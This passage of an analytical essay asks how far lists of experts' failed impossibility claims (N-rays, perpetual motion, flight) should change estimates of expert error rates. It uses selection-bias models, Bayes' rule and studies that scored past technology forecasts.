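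The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in 1904 and described what he saw in a letter to *Nature*, which Kook Science's *N ray* reproduces. When he could not see the spark change, his hosts said his eyes weren't sensitive enough. He suggested that they watch the screen and say when he put his hand in the path of the rays, and they never got it right. Another experiment used an aluminium prism that was supposed to bend the rays. Wood asked his hosts to tell from the screen which way round he had placed it, and they were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue. He also secretly replaced a steel file, which supposedly gave off N-rays, with a piece of wood of the same shape, and the observer still reported the effect.

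Blondlot's supporters also had photographs in which the spark looked brighter with the rays than without them. Wood noticed that the spark's brightness varied by about 25 percent anyway, and that the experimenter, who knew which side was which, moved the plate by hand every five seconds. The experimenter might have unintentionally exposed one side slightly longer. Wood proposed taking a dozen or more photographs through two sealed screens, one containing wet paper, which was supposed to block the rays, and the other dry paper. The photographer would not know which screen was which.

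Later accounts concentrate on a trick with the prism. APS's *September 1904* describes how Wood removed it in the dark and Blondlot went on seeing the same pattern, and MIT Libraries (2011) adds that Wood put it in his pocket. Wood's letter mentions the trick in one sentence and names neither Blondlot nor the laboratory. The trick probably helped people remember the episode. In Retraction Watch's *Why don’t journalists circle back to cover retractions?* (2026), the researcher Malgorzata Iwaniec-Thompson says that the media prefer stories of individual misconduct to those of systemic failure, partly because they read like detective work. Hardly anyone remembers the many other physicists who, according to Wood, had spent "days and weeks in fruitless efforts" to find the rays, though they were right as well.

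N-rays could go on a list of experts' mistakes, with Blondlot, Charpentier and the laboratories that agreed with them, or on a list of experts' successes, with Wood and the physicists who saw nothing. Both groups were large, so the case can be used either to criticise experts or to defend them.

Even the doubters' success is weak evidence of how well scientists forecast technology. Wood was judging whether a reported effect was real, and he could check in an afternoon. Someone who says that nobody will ever build a certain machine is also predicting what materials, money and discoveries will become available. A good experimenter might be poor at that kind of prediction. Cold fusion raised both kinds of question, because its supporters reported a laboratory effect and promised a source of power. Physicists who failed to reproduce the effect had good reason to doubt the power source, but their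 experiments tested only the effect.

### One correct judgement or a thousand?

Even if dozens of laboratories confirmed N-rays, their reports would not count as dozens of independent pieces of evidence. The observers were looking for faint changes by eye and knew what they were supposed to see, so they could all make the same mistake. Correct denials can be overcounted in the same way. A thousand rejections of perpetual motion machines may all rest on one correct judgement, that energy is conserved.

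Some of the designs are also very old. One Chinese application that Spruson & Ferguson describe uses a loop of chain lying partly on a slope, with the heavier hanging part supposedly pulling the rest round for ever. The Flemish engineer Simon Stevin described a similar loop in 1586, assumed that it could not turn for ever, and used this to work out how weights balance on slopes. An examiner who rejects the design today is right, but is not judging a new idea.

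The share of impossibility claims that proved right depends heavily on the unit of counting, as an invented example shows. Suppose that eminent people state 1,500 times that perpetual motion is impossible and 100 times that powered flight is. They also reject 1,000 particular perpetual motion machines and 50 flying machines. Only one of these machines, a flying machine, works.

| What is counted | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
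|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 100 | 1,600 | 6% |
| Devices | 1 | 1,050 | 0.1% |
| Independent questions | 1 | 2 | 50% |

All three error rates describe the same people and events. Counting statements gives the most weight to whatever people talk about most. Counting devices favours the sceptics even for flight, because nearly all early flying machines stayed on the ground and anyone who doubted a particular one was usually right. The American patent office correctly rejected a flapping machine decades after the Wright brothers flew. Counting questions treats the whole history of perpetual motion as one success for the sceptics and the whole history of flight as one failure.

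Whether to count by device or by question should depend on what the reader wants to know. Somebody deciding whether to invest in another magnetic motor should look at how earlier magnetic motors turned out. But a reader who hears an expert rule out an entirely new kind of technology needs the error rate by question, which is much less precise because there are far fewer separate questions than devices.

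Statisticians have a formula for cases between these extremes. If *n* verdicts tend to be right or wrong together, with a correlation of *r* between any two, they carry about as much information about the error rate as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For 1,000 verdicts, that is about 91 at a correlation of 0.01, about ten at 0.1, and exactly one at 1. The correlation between verdicts on perpetual motion machines must be close to 1, since a single law rules out most of the machines. Early flying machines failed for more varied reasons, such as weak engines and poor controls, so the verdicts on them were more independent.

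Nobody can measure *r* precisely for historical denials, but we can test whether two denials belong to the same question by asking whether a single discovery would overturn both. If someone found a way to create energy from nothing, that would overturn the rejection of both the motor that powers its own generator and the self-turning chain. It would not show that anyone could square the circle, so that denial counts separately.

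Anyone who counts the successes by question must count the failures the same way. Kelvin, Newcomb and Melville each dismissed powered flight, but their three statements concern one question, and the Wright brothers proved them all wrong at once. Aird noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell rely on the same few cases. A long list of failed impossibility claims may therefore cover only a handful of questions.

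### Sorting denials by their grounds

When experts say that something can't be done, they may be relying on a well-tested law, the limits of current engineering, cost or lack of demand, or the fact that nobody can think of a method. Some of these reasons are much better than others. There are no reliable error rates for these groups of claims, but the examples give good reason to expect the rates to differ.

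Denials based on a well-tested law should be wrong least often, provided the law forbids the result however anyone tries to achieve it. The conservation of energy, for example, rules out perpetual motion whether the inventor uses magnets, water or chains. A denial is weaker if it also relies on an assumption about what else exists. Clarke imagines telling a scientist around 1890 that two pieces of uranium 235 would release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal when brought together. The scientist would object that energy has to come from somewhere, and that no known source could supply so much. He would be right about the conservation of energy, which the atomic bomb obeys, but wrong to assume that scientists already knew every source.

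Newcomb's case against flight also relied on a true relation between an object's weight and its surface area. The fair method is to classify each denial by the reason the expert gave at the time, so Newcomb counts as someone who appealed to a law and was mistaken. If we excluded him because he had only misunderstood the law, and did the same with every other failure, we would never count a denial based on a law as wrong.

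Impossibility claims based on engineering limits should be fairly reliable over a few years but much less reliable over a century, because the limits can be real and still not last. In the nineteenth century the mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer. Clarke says Babbage could not build it because nobody could make cogs and gears precisely enough. A dozen years after Babbage died in 1871, his biographer wrote that the machine "doubtless will forever remain, a theoretical possibility". He would have been right if he had said "for the next fifty years". Clarke's explanation is uncertain, though, because in 1991 the Science Museum in London completed a working version of one of Babbage's simpler calculating machines, using parts no more precise than the workshops of his day could have made.

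Judgements about cost and demand often go wrong because an invention can change both. In a talk given around 1970 about life in 2001, Clarke described a chief engineer of the British post office who saw no need for the telephone because Britain had "plenty of messenger boys". Others said that cars would be of little use because there were no roads outside the cities. Clarke also told a story, which he admitted might be apocryphal, about a committee that rejected the printing press because hardly anyone could read. In each case the sceptics described the present correctly but didn't expect it to change. Still, lack of demand is often a good reason for doubt. In the same talk Clarke predicted that within a couple of decades families would receive a month's dehydrated meals in a single package. Anyone who objected that most people wouldn't want them would have been right, but no one would have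 recorded the objection.

The weakest reason for saying "never" is that nobody can think of a method. Clarke calls this a failure of imagination, and distinguishes it from a failure of nerve, in which experts have the necessary facts but refuse to accept what follows from them. Comte couldn't have foreseen the spectroscope, so his ignorance was reasonable, but he could conclude from it only that no method existed in 1835. A denial like his may well be right for the next few years, but it gets weaker over longer periods because people have more time to find a method.

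Patent cases show the same difference on a small scale. The patent office could safely reject Newman's motor because it would have broken a law that physicists had tested for more than a century. No such law ruled out the leukaemia drugs, so an examiner who is equally suspicious of both will make more mistakes about the drugs.

### Clarke, Asimov and Sagan

Clarke's first law says that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible. Part of this pattern follows from the wording of the claims, not from how well old scientists judge. When a claim has no deadline, one success proves that the thing is possible, but continued failure never fully proves that it is impossible. If we look only at claims that events have settled, the law will therefore seem to hold for scientists of any age, and for people who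 know no science.

Predictions lose this advantage when they include a date. In his talk Clarke said that humans would make contact with intelligent extraterrestrials "one day", which no event can refute. He also said that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001, and they did not. Claims that something already exists can also be checked, and the optimistic half of the law is unreliable for them. Blondlot was a distinguished physicist in his fifties when he announced N-rays, which do not exist. BBVA OpenMind notes that perpetual motion attracted Robert Boyle and Johann Bernoulli, who were among the best scientists of their time.

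Clarke attributes such errors to too much knowledge, which he says can "clog the wheels of imagination". If he is right, older experts should wrongly call things impossible more often than younger experts who face the same questions. That is a good hypothesis, but testing it would also require records of when each group was right to call something impossible.

Isaac Asimov, a biochemist and science fiction writer, replied to his friend Clarke in a magazine essay in February 1977. He accepted Clarke's law but added an exception. When the lay public rallies around an idea that distinguished but elderly scientists denounce, and supports it "with great fervor and emotion", the scientists are probably right. He reasoned that people believe what comforts them and that few have learned to weigh evidence. *Asimov's Corollary* (2025), a blog post that quotes the essay at length, applies the exception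 to the beliefs that vaccines cause autism and that climate change is a hoax, and suggests changing "probably" to "almost certainly".

Unlike Clarke, Asimov offers a way to tell one denial from another. People may keep believing a false idea despite the evidence because it comforts them, and free energy is a very comforting idea. Scientific American's *Perpetual Motion* (1852) reports that many Americans still thought the French Academy was offering a great prize for a perpetual motion machine, 77 years after the Academy had refused to examine any more of them.

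But true ideas can also excite the public. Millions of Americans watched Disney's television programme about space travel in 1955, the year before Woolley dismissed the idea. Clarke says Rutherford often made fun of "sensation mongers" who promised atomic power. Fervour is evidence against an idea only if it is more common among the false ideas that scientists reject than among the true ones, and Asimov did not count either. People may also decide only afterwards which enthusiasm was "fervour" and which was foresight. His corollary is most useful as a warning that popularity can't make up for missing evidence. It adds almost nothing in cases like N-rays, where the enthusiasts were scientists.

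Sagan's remark that people "also laughed at Bozo the Clown" is a smaller claim and easier to defend. The sentences before it, which Quotewise includes, show that he was answering people with fringe beliefs who compare themselves to ridiculed geniuses. One example is enough to establish his point that being laughed at does not make someone a genius, and he does not say what share of ridiculed people are geniuses. La Frainaye, with his square roots, would be a better example than Bozo, who wanted people to laugh and had no invention to defend.

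Two of the people Sagan names as wrongly ridiculed also provide examples of correct denials. Columbus's critics said that Asia was too far for him to reach by sailing west, and they were right. He survived because an unexpected continent was in the way. Robert Fulton, whose steamboat people mocked before it succeeded in 1807, went to see a perpetual motion machine Charles Redheffer was exhibiting in New York in 1813. Fulton decided it was a fraud, pulled away some boards and found a hidden belt that led to a man turning a crank in another room.

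## Working out how much a list should change an estimate

A reader who has checked a list's quotations, settled who counts as an expert and allowed for the missing successes still has to decide how far to change their mind. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the calculation. In its odds form the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is under one hypothesis as under its rival. Suppose a reader thinks experts are wrong in either 1 percent or 50 percent of their impossibility claims and considers the two rates equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. Evidence that is eight times as probable at the 50 percent rate raises the odds to 8 to 1 in favor of that rate, a probability of about 89 percent. The odds stay at 1 to 1 if the evidence is equally probable at both rates.

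The hard part is describing the evidence correctly. Someone who reads a list of ten failures has learned that a compiler looked for experts who were wrong and found ten. That is much less surprising than ten experts, picked before anyone knew the outcome, all being wrong.

### Failures that somebody went looking for

Aird makes this argument in a footnote to *Failures in technology forecasting?*. He describes Ord's and Yudkowsky's evidence as showing that people who wanted examples of forecasting mistakes found four. He thinks they would be almost as likely to find four if experts were right 99 percent of the time as if experts were right 1 percent of the time.

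A simple model shows when he is right. Suppose experts have made *N* separate impossibility claims, a share *q* of them are wrong, and a searcher finds each wrong one with probability *r*. Any given claim then has a probability of *qr* of being wrong and also ending up on the list. If the claims are independent, the number of failures on the list follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *N* tosses of a biased coin, with a mean of *Nqr*. The probability of finding at least ten is

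1 − Σ C(*N*, *k*) (*qr*)^*k* (1 − *qr*)^(*N* − *k*), summed over *k* from 0 to 9

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* claims out of *N*.

Suppose a searcher checks 2,000 claims and finds every failure, so *r* is 1. If experts are wrong 1 percent of the time, the searcher should find about 20 failures, and the chance of finding at least ten is about 0.995. If experts are wrong half the time, the searcher should find about 1,000, and the chance of finding at least ten is almost 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by 0.995, or about 1.005. A reader who gave a 50 percent probability to experts being wrong half the time, rather than 1 percent of the time, should raise it to about 50.1 percent. For a list of only four cases, the ratio is even closer to 1.

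The same four stories would be much stronger evidence for the higher error rate if someone had drawn four claims at random from the 2,000 and all four had failed. The probability of that is 0.5⁴, or one in 16, if the error rate is 50 percent, and 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, if it is 1 percent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6.25 million. Even a reader who had put the odds at 1,000 to 1 against the higher rate should end up at 6,250 to 1 in its favour.

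Yudkowsky explained the principle in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), ten years before he used the Wright and Fermi stories. He describes a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with each equally likely. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how that person chose which tosses to report.

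In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, Davis (2019) works out two of the possible answers. If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three tosses whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds, making them 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven tosses must have been tails, so the odds are 1 to 16, a probability of 0.06.

A compiler of failures usually follows a different rule and stops after picking a few good examples. If the speaker would have named three heads whenever there were at least three, the probability that the coin favours heads is about 0.59. Even the coin that favours tails gives three or more heads in ten tosses 70 percent of the time, so the report is only weak evidence, and it becomes weaker with more tosses. Davis points out that a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time will produce about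 100 tails in 10,000 tosses, which is enough for someone to present it as a coin that favours tails.

### When a selected list is informative

A selected list can still be informative. The table shows how the likelihood ratio for a list of at least ten failures changes with the number of claims and the thoroughness of the search. The ratio compares an error rate of 50 percent with one of 1 percent. In every row, the searcher is practically certain to find at least ten failures if the error rate is 50 percent.

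| Claims (*N*) | Chance of finding each error (*r*) | Expected finds at 1% error rate | Chance of at least ten at 1% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10% | 20 | 0.995 | 1.005 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 20 | 0.995 | 1.005 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 10 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 0.0003 | 3,600 |
| 200 | 100% | 2 | 0.00004 | 25,000 |

A list of failures is informative when the same search would probably have found fewer if the experts were reliable. If there were only 200 claims, experts with a 1 percent error rate would have made about two mistakes, so ten would be very hard to explain. A cursory search has the same effect as a small pool, so ten failures found in an afternoon are better evidence against the experts than the same ten found over ten years in the archives.

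The row with 10,000 claims uses the survival rates from the earlier anthology example. In practice, nobody knows how large the pool was or how thoroughly it was searched, and this uncertainty severely limits the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader considers the 2,000-claim pool with a perfect search and the 200-claim pool equally likely. At the 1 percent error rate, the chance of at least ten finds is about half of 0.995, or 0.50, so the likelihood ratio is only 2. If the reader gives the larger pool a 10 percent chance, the ratio is about 10. As a rule of thumb, the ratio can't be much more than 1 divided by the probability that the compiler had a pool large enough to produce the list anyway.

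*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) models this kind of uncertainty mathematically. A sender has real data, may leave out any part of it, and wants to persuade a receiver who doesn't know how much there was. Senders with a lot of unfavourable data can drop the worst of it and pass for senders with a small, favourable set. This hurts senders who have little data and disclose all of it, because the receiver has to be suspicious of them too. A compiler who found ten failures among 50 claims is in the same position, since the list looks just like one drawn from 5,000 claims. Compilers can fix this by publishing the number of claims they examined.

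People lower their estimates when they know the pool was large, but by too little. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students and an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. The letter A appeared on 45 percent of the balls in a red urn and 10 percent of those in a yellow one. One player knew the urn's colour, saw a number of balls drawn from it, and earned more the more confident a second player became that the urn was red. In some sessions the first player could show the second player only one ball.

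If that ball was the only one drawn, an A makes the probability of a red urn 0.45 divided by 0.55, or 82 percent, which was also the average guess. If the player had 50 balls to choose from and always showed the best one, even a yellow urn would almost certainly have supplied an A, so the right answer falls to about 50 percent. The average guess fell only to 64 percent. Some players refused to show a misleading A, which made an A slightly stronger evidence of a red urn than this calculation assumes, but Farina and colleagues found that the guesses were still too high.

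The model also assumes that the claims are independent, and many are not. Suppose the 2,000 claims consist of 20 statements on each of 100 questions, and the statements on each question are either all right or all wrong. At a 1 percent error rate, there is a 37 percent chance that experts got every question right, in which case even a perfect search would find no failures. The likelihood ratio for a list of ten rises from 1.005 to about 1.6. But the ten entries might then all concern one question and count as only one failure.

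### A list that claims to be complete

The calculation so far has treated the list as evidence that the compiler found *at least* ten failures. This is usually right, because most compilers stop when they have enough. But if a compiler credibly says that the list contains every failure in the pool, then exactly ten of the 2,000 claims failed. That is an error rate of 0.5 percent, which makes the list strong evidence that the experts are reliable.

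Yudkowsky discussed a similar effect in a comment under his 2007 essay, in which a "clever arguer" lists true signs that a box contains a diamond. The listener's probability that the box contains the diamond should rise with each sign, because the arguer might have many more. It should drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener then knows there are no more. Another commenter added that a run of poor arguments should lower the probability even before the arguer stops, since people tend to begin with their best ones.

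A long book of failures can therefore be weaker evidence against experts than it looks, if the editors tried hard to find every failure. Editors seldom say whether they did. Davis writes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind", and advises anyone who has to filter evidence to be open about the filter.

### Replies to Aird

Several people objected to Aird's post because they thought the famous cases were stronger evidence than he allowed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts developments in AI, argued that even hand-picked anecdotes are useful if they come from a small enough set. If there have been only 100 important technological advances, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2 percent of important advances took almost the whole world by surprise, regardless of how anyone picked those two. Aird thought this was a good point, because Ord and Yudkowsky care mostly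 about the most important technologies.

The arithmetic is right, but it covers only technologies that arrived. In the arrivals column of the fourfold table, at least two out of 100 were surprises. The error rate of experts' denials comes from the row of dismissed ideas, and Kokotajlo's 2 percent could go with very different error rates. If experts confidently denied 1,000 ideas and only those two arrived, they were wrong 0.2 percent of the time. If they denied only four and the same two arrived, they were wrong half the time.

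His figure also assumes that the 100 advances were chosen without regard to how surprising they were. He admitted that he had no principled way to judge importance, and a dramatic surprise probably makes an invention seem more important. With a list of 1,000 advances, the bound falls to 0.2 percent. The share of past advances that were surprises is only a rough guide to the next one. If each advance had a 0.5 percent chance of being such a surprise, a hundred advances would still include two or more about 9 percent of the time. A bound on surprises among important advances is still more useful to someone deciding whether to prepare for a technology that nobody expects than to someone judging a particular expert.

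Another commenter defended small samples in general, with an example from Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*. Someone who has no idea what a gram is could guess that a jelly baby weighs 0.1 grams or 1,000. Weighing one sweet from the packet shows the order of magnitude of the weight. The commenter felt he had learned a similar amount from finding confident denials of technologies that were only months away.

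The jelly baby is informative because it comes out of the packet at random. Suppose a reader starts by considering every expert error rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, which gives an average of 50 percent. Four failures out of four random draws raise the average to 83 percent. Four failures that a perfect searcher found among 2,000 claims raise it to about 50.1 percent. Aird replied that his post had put too much weight on the size of the sample and that he should have stressed how people had chosen it, and he edited the section to reflect this.

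The commenter did learn something, though, if he had previously thought that such mistakes never happened. If experts' denials were wrong only once in a million times, the chance of even one failure among 2,000 claims would be about 0.2 percent. At a 1 percent error rate, at least one failure would be practically certain. A perfect searcher is thus about 500 times more likely to find an authentic case at the higher rate. Aird also says the cases should not change people's minds much unless they began by thinking that experts are almost certainly right, and he suspects that many people do begin there.

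### Why the same cases keep coming back

Aird also cautiously suggests that the repetition of the same few murky cases may count slightly in the experts' favour, because writers looking for failed predictions would presumably use clear ones if they were common. He still thinks a shared source is the more likely explanation for the repetition, and says that actively searching for better cases would be preferable to his speculation.

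Theory gives good support to the idea that weak evidence from a determined advocate is revealing. In another version of the urn experiment, players could show three balls. Farina and colleagues calculated how closely a rational guess should follow the true colour if players always show their three best. The correlation was 0.69 when there were three balls to choose from, 0.84 with ten, and 0.22 with 50. It is higher with ten than with three because a player who can't find three good balls among ten probably has a yellow urn, and it falls with 50 because almost everyone can find three.

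*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) proves a more general result about a reader who sees only the best few observations and knows how many there were to choose from. If the random variation in the data follows a bell curve, such a sample tells the reader more than a random one of the same size, just as bad exam answers tell an examiner more when the student chose the questions. If the variation follows an exponential distribution, where extreme values are more common, the selected sample tells the reader less.

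The argument is weak when applied to Ord and Yudkowsky, because neither was trying to find the clearest failures in history. Writers also have a good reason to use stories that readers already know, since an obscure but clear-cut failure in industrial chemistry would take several paragraphs to explain, while Rutherford's takes one sentence.

If two people had searched independently, the overlap between their lists could be used to estimate the total number of failures. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking some fish, releasing them and checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. Suppose two compilers each find 40 failures, and 10 appear on both lists. The second compiler found a quarter of the first one's failures, which suggests that the second search found about a quarter of all failures. If 40 is a quarter of the total, there should be about 160 in all.

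The method fails when compilers copy from one another, because copying makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small. All three of Ord's cases are also among Yudkowsky's four, so the formula gives an estimate of four failed forecasts in the history of technology. Fame has a similar but milder effect, because every compiler finds the famous errors and most miss the obscure ones.

### What a list can establish

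One authentic failure shows that experts can be wrong about this kind of question, however the compiler found it. Yudkowsky warns in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* against using selection as an excuse to ignore every unwelcome argument. It would be wrong, for example, to dismiss Comte's mistake about the stars just because the compiler wanted to find it.

A list also gives a useful lower bound on the error rate when the pool is small and somebody has counted it. If a journal printed 50 impossibility claims in a decade and a hostile reader found ten authentic failures among them, at least 20 percent were wrong. The reader's hostility doesn't affect this bound, because the ten claims would be wrong whoever found them. Ten failures in a pool of 2,000 would give a lower bound of only 0.5 percent.

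The bound can be far below the true rate if most errors go unnoticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give an example from scientific publishing. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had formally retracted about 6 in every 100,000. A statistical model gave an estimate of between 100 and 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. On that estimate, *r* in the binomial model was between about 1 in 16 and 1 in 160. Ord and colleagues treat even these higher figures as a lower bound, since a paper can contain a serious flaw that nobody notices or that doesn't lead to a retraction.

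They use such figures to limit extreme confidence. An expert who calculates that a disaster has a one in a billion chance has really given its probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the expert's argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the estimate, which is a thousand times the expert's own figure. Even if the expert says disaster is "impossible", that one in a million remains. The correction matters only for extreme claims, and the same doubts would barely change an estimate of 10 percent.

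A flaw in an argument does not make its conclusion false, as one of their own cases shows. Before an American particle collider began operating in 2000, physicists argued that it could not destroy the Earth, partly because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this argument suffered from survivorship bias, because observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. When they corrected the argument, the estimated risk fell from about two in a billion a year to less than one in a trillion.

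Finally, a reader can use a list of failures to check whether a new denial might be wrong in the same way as an earlier one. Ord and colleagues sort scientific errors by whether the theory, the model or the calculation was at fault. Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using a theory that was incomplete, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons in a 1954 test and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

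*Technology Forecasting*, an online essay, describes another common error, in which a critic shows that one method will fail and concludes that nobody can reach the goal. A critic of the Wright brothers could correctly have said that their machine would never fly like a bird, but the goal was to fly by any method, and balloons, propellers, jets and rockets all achieved it. If each of five independent ways to do something has an 80 percent chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The essay makes an exception for laws of physics that rule out every method and for projects with a single unavoidable bottleneck.

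The essay's main examples, including the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and Edison's light bulb, are projects that succeeded. People also tried many ways to turn lead into gold by chemistry, and they failed. So a familiar flaw in an expert's reasoning weakens that reasoning, but it is evidence that the expert is wrong only if the flaw is more common among denials that failed than among those that held up. A list of only failed denials can't show whether this is the case.

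### Small error rates and large losses

A denial that is very probably right can still be a poor basis for a decision. Suppose experts say a technology will never work. An investor could spend $10 million on it and receive $100 million if the experts are wrong. A government could spend $10 million on precautions that would reduce the loss from $1 billion to $500 million if the technology arrived and caused harm.

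| Chance that the experts are wrong | Investor's expected return on $10 million | Loss the government can expect to avoid for $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 3% | $3 million | $15 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $250 million |

The investor breaks even at an error rate of 10 percent and the government at 2 percent, because they stand to lose different things. If both accept an error rate of 3 percent, the investor should believe the experts and keep the money, while the government should take the precautions.

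The government therefore needs to know whether the error rate is nearer 1 percent or 3 percent, and a list of failures barely helps with that. Someone who could find every failure in a pool of 2,000 claims would almost certainly find at least ten at either rate. Ord's argument still holds because it requires only that the error rate not be negligible, and the threshold falls as the possible loss grows. If the technology could cause a loss of $100 billion, the precautions would be worth their cost at one chance in 5,000, provided they still halved the loss.

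Asking more experts may not lower the risk much either. If three experts reached their denials independently and each had a 3 percent chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong less than once in 30,000 times. But experts can reach the same answer by the same shortcut. *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Alexander, 2022) describes rules of thumb such as assuming that a new technology won't change everything. These rules are right so often that an expert can rely on them entirely, and such an expert's opinion adds nothing to the rule. If all three experts apply the same rule, the chance that they are all wrong is still 3 percent.

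Ord and colleagues applied the calculation to a real decision, whether to switch on the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Some people feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists had concluded there was no significant risk. The world's population was then about 6.5 billion, so if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster had to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, the probability of disaster given such a flaw had to be below 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues thought it would be overly bold to assume so low a figure without further argument.

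They had no evidence that the figure was higher, either, and they said the numbers were only illustrations. The collider has been colliding particles since 2009 without harm. This is little evidence of who was right, because a safe start was almost certain whether the risk was one in a billion or one in a thousand. The likelihood ratio between those two estimates is about 1.001.

Taken too far, this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. The 3 percent is an average from an invented example, and it doesn't apply to a perpetual motion machine, because denials that rest on the conservation of energy have a far better record than that. Someone who wants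 money for precautions has to show both that the denial belongs to a less reliable group and that the loss would be large. If the government took the same precautions against all 1,000 dismissed ideas in the earlier example, it would spend $10 billion. That would be worthwhile if each of the 30 ideas that arrived threatened a loss of $1 billion, but most inventions that experts wrongly dismiss are harmless, as the phonograph was.

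## Finding forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out

A list of failures can't show whether experts' denials are wrong 1 percent of the time or 3 percent. To find out, researchers need a closed set of forecasts, one that nobody can add to or trim after seeing the outcomes. They then need to score every forecast, including the dull ones, by a rule written down in advance. Without such a rule, a scorer who already admires or dislikes the forecaster can read almost any vague sentence as right or wrong.

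Forecasters occasionally fix a set of predictions themselves before the outcomes are known. In *predictions scorecard* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks began scoring predictions with specific dates that he had published a year earlier and refused to edit, even to correct typos. But some of the dates run to 2050, and he scores the predictions himself. Researchers who want answers sooner look for an old document that people kept for reasons other than its accuracy, and score every prediction in it.

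### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

The best-known document of this kind is *The Year 2000*, which Herman Kahn published with Anthony Wiener in 1967. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. The book made Kahn famous as a futurist decades before anyone could check the list, so its fame did not depend on how the predictions turned out.

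Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds score all one hundred forecasts. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, each judge used a five-point scale that ran from "Bingo" through "Not Yet" to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?", and a forecast counted as accurate if its average was in the top two grades. About 45 percent were accurate by this standard. The judges gave high marks to the forecasts of widespread business computing and direct-to-home satellite broadcasts, and the lowest marks to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

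Kahn and Wiener had apparently expected to do far better. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to arrive, or only that they thought most of the hundred had good prospects. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because of the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener called those even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities from about 17 to 83 percent. Anything on the main list should therefore have been more than 83 percent likely. They were badly overconfident whether one uses that figure or 90 to 95 percent.

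Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, judges the same result more favourably. He accepts that past futurists were overconfident but thinks this is a separate question from whether they could say anything interesting that had a reasonable chance of being right. A 45 percent success rate on bold predictions 33 years ahead may show real knowledge, even if the people who made them were too confident. Both judgements can be correct, since Muehlhauser's helps readers decide how much to trust a forecaster's stated confidence and Karnofsky's helps them decide whether to read futurists at all.

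Albright's judges rated about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication as accurate, but fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to computing's steady trends of rising capability and falling cost, which people could already see in 1967. The economist John Kay, writing about the same book, argues that anyone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change would have expected far too much progress in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

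### Other closed sets

Forecasts made in the 1990s about military technology scored much higher. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described warfare in 2020, and kept five, one of them a novel. They extracted 81 forecasts, including one that tanks would fire laser-guided munitions. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts within their expertise from 0 to 1. A forecast earned full marks if a complete system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally.

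The average score was 0.76. As in Albright's study, information technology scored highest, with 0.87 for sensing, communication and electronic warfare compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. The result depends on the scoring rule, and is 81 percent if every forecast that was at least half right counts as a success. Kott and Perconti also give a figure of 89 percent, which counts any forecast that pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still active. That test is far too easy to pass, since a forecast of fusion power would have passed it in any decade since the 1950s.

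They also removed the forecasters' caveats. If a forecaster wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in research, they scored it as a prediction that the technology would be available by then. This makes the forecasts easier to score but hides the difference between confident and cautious forecasters.

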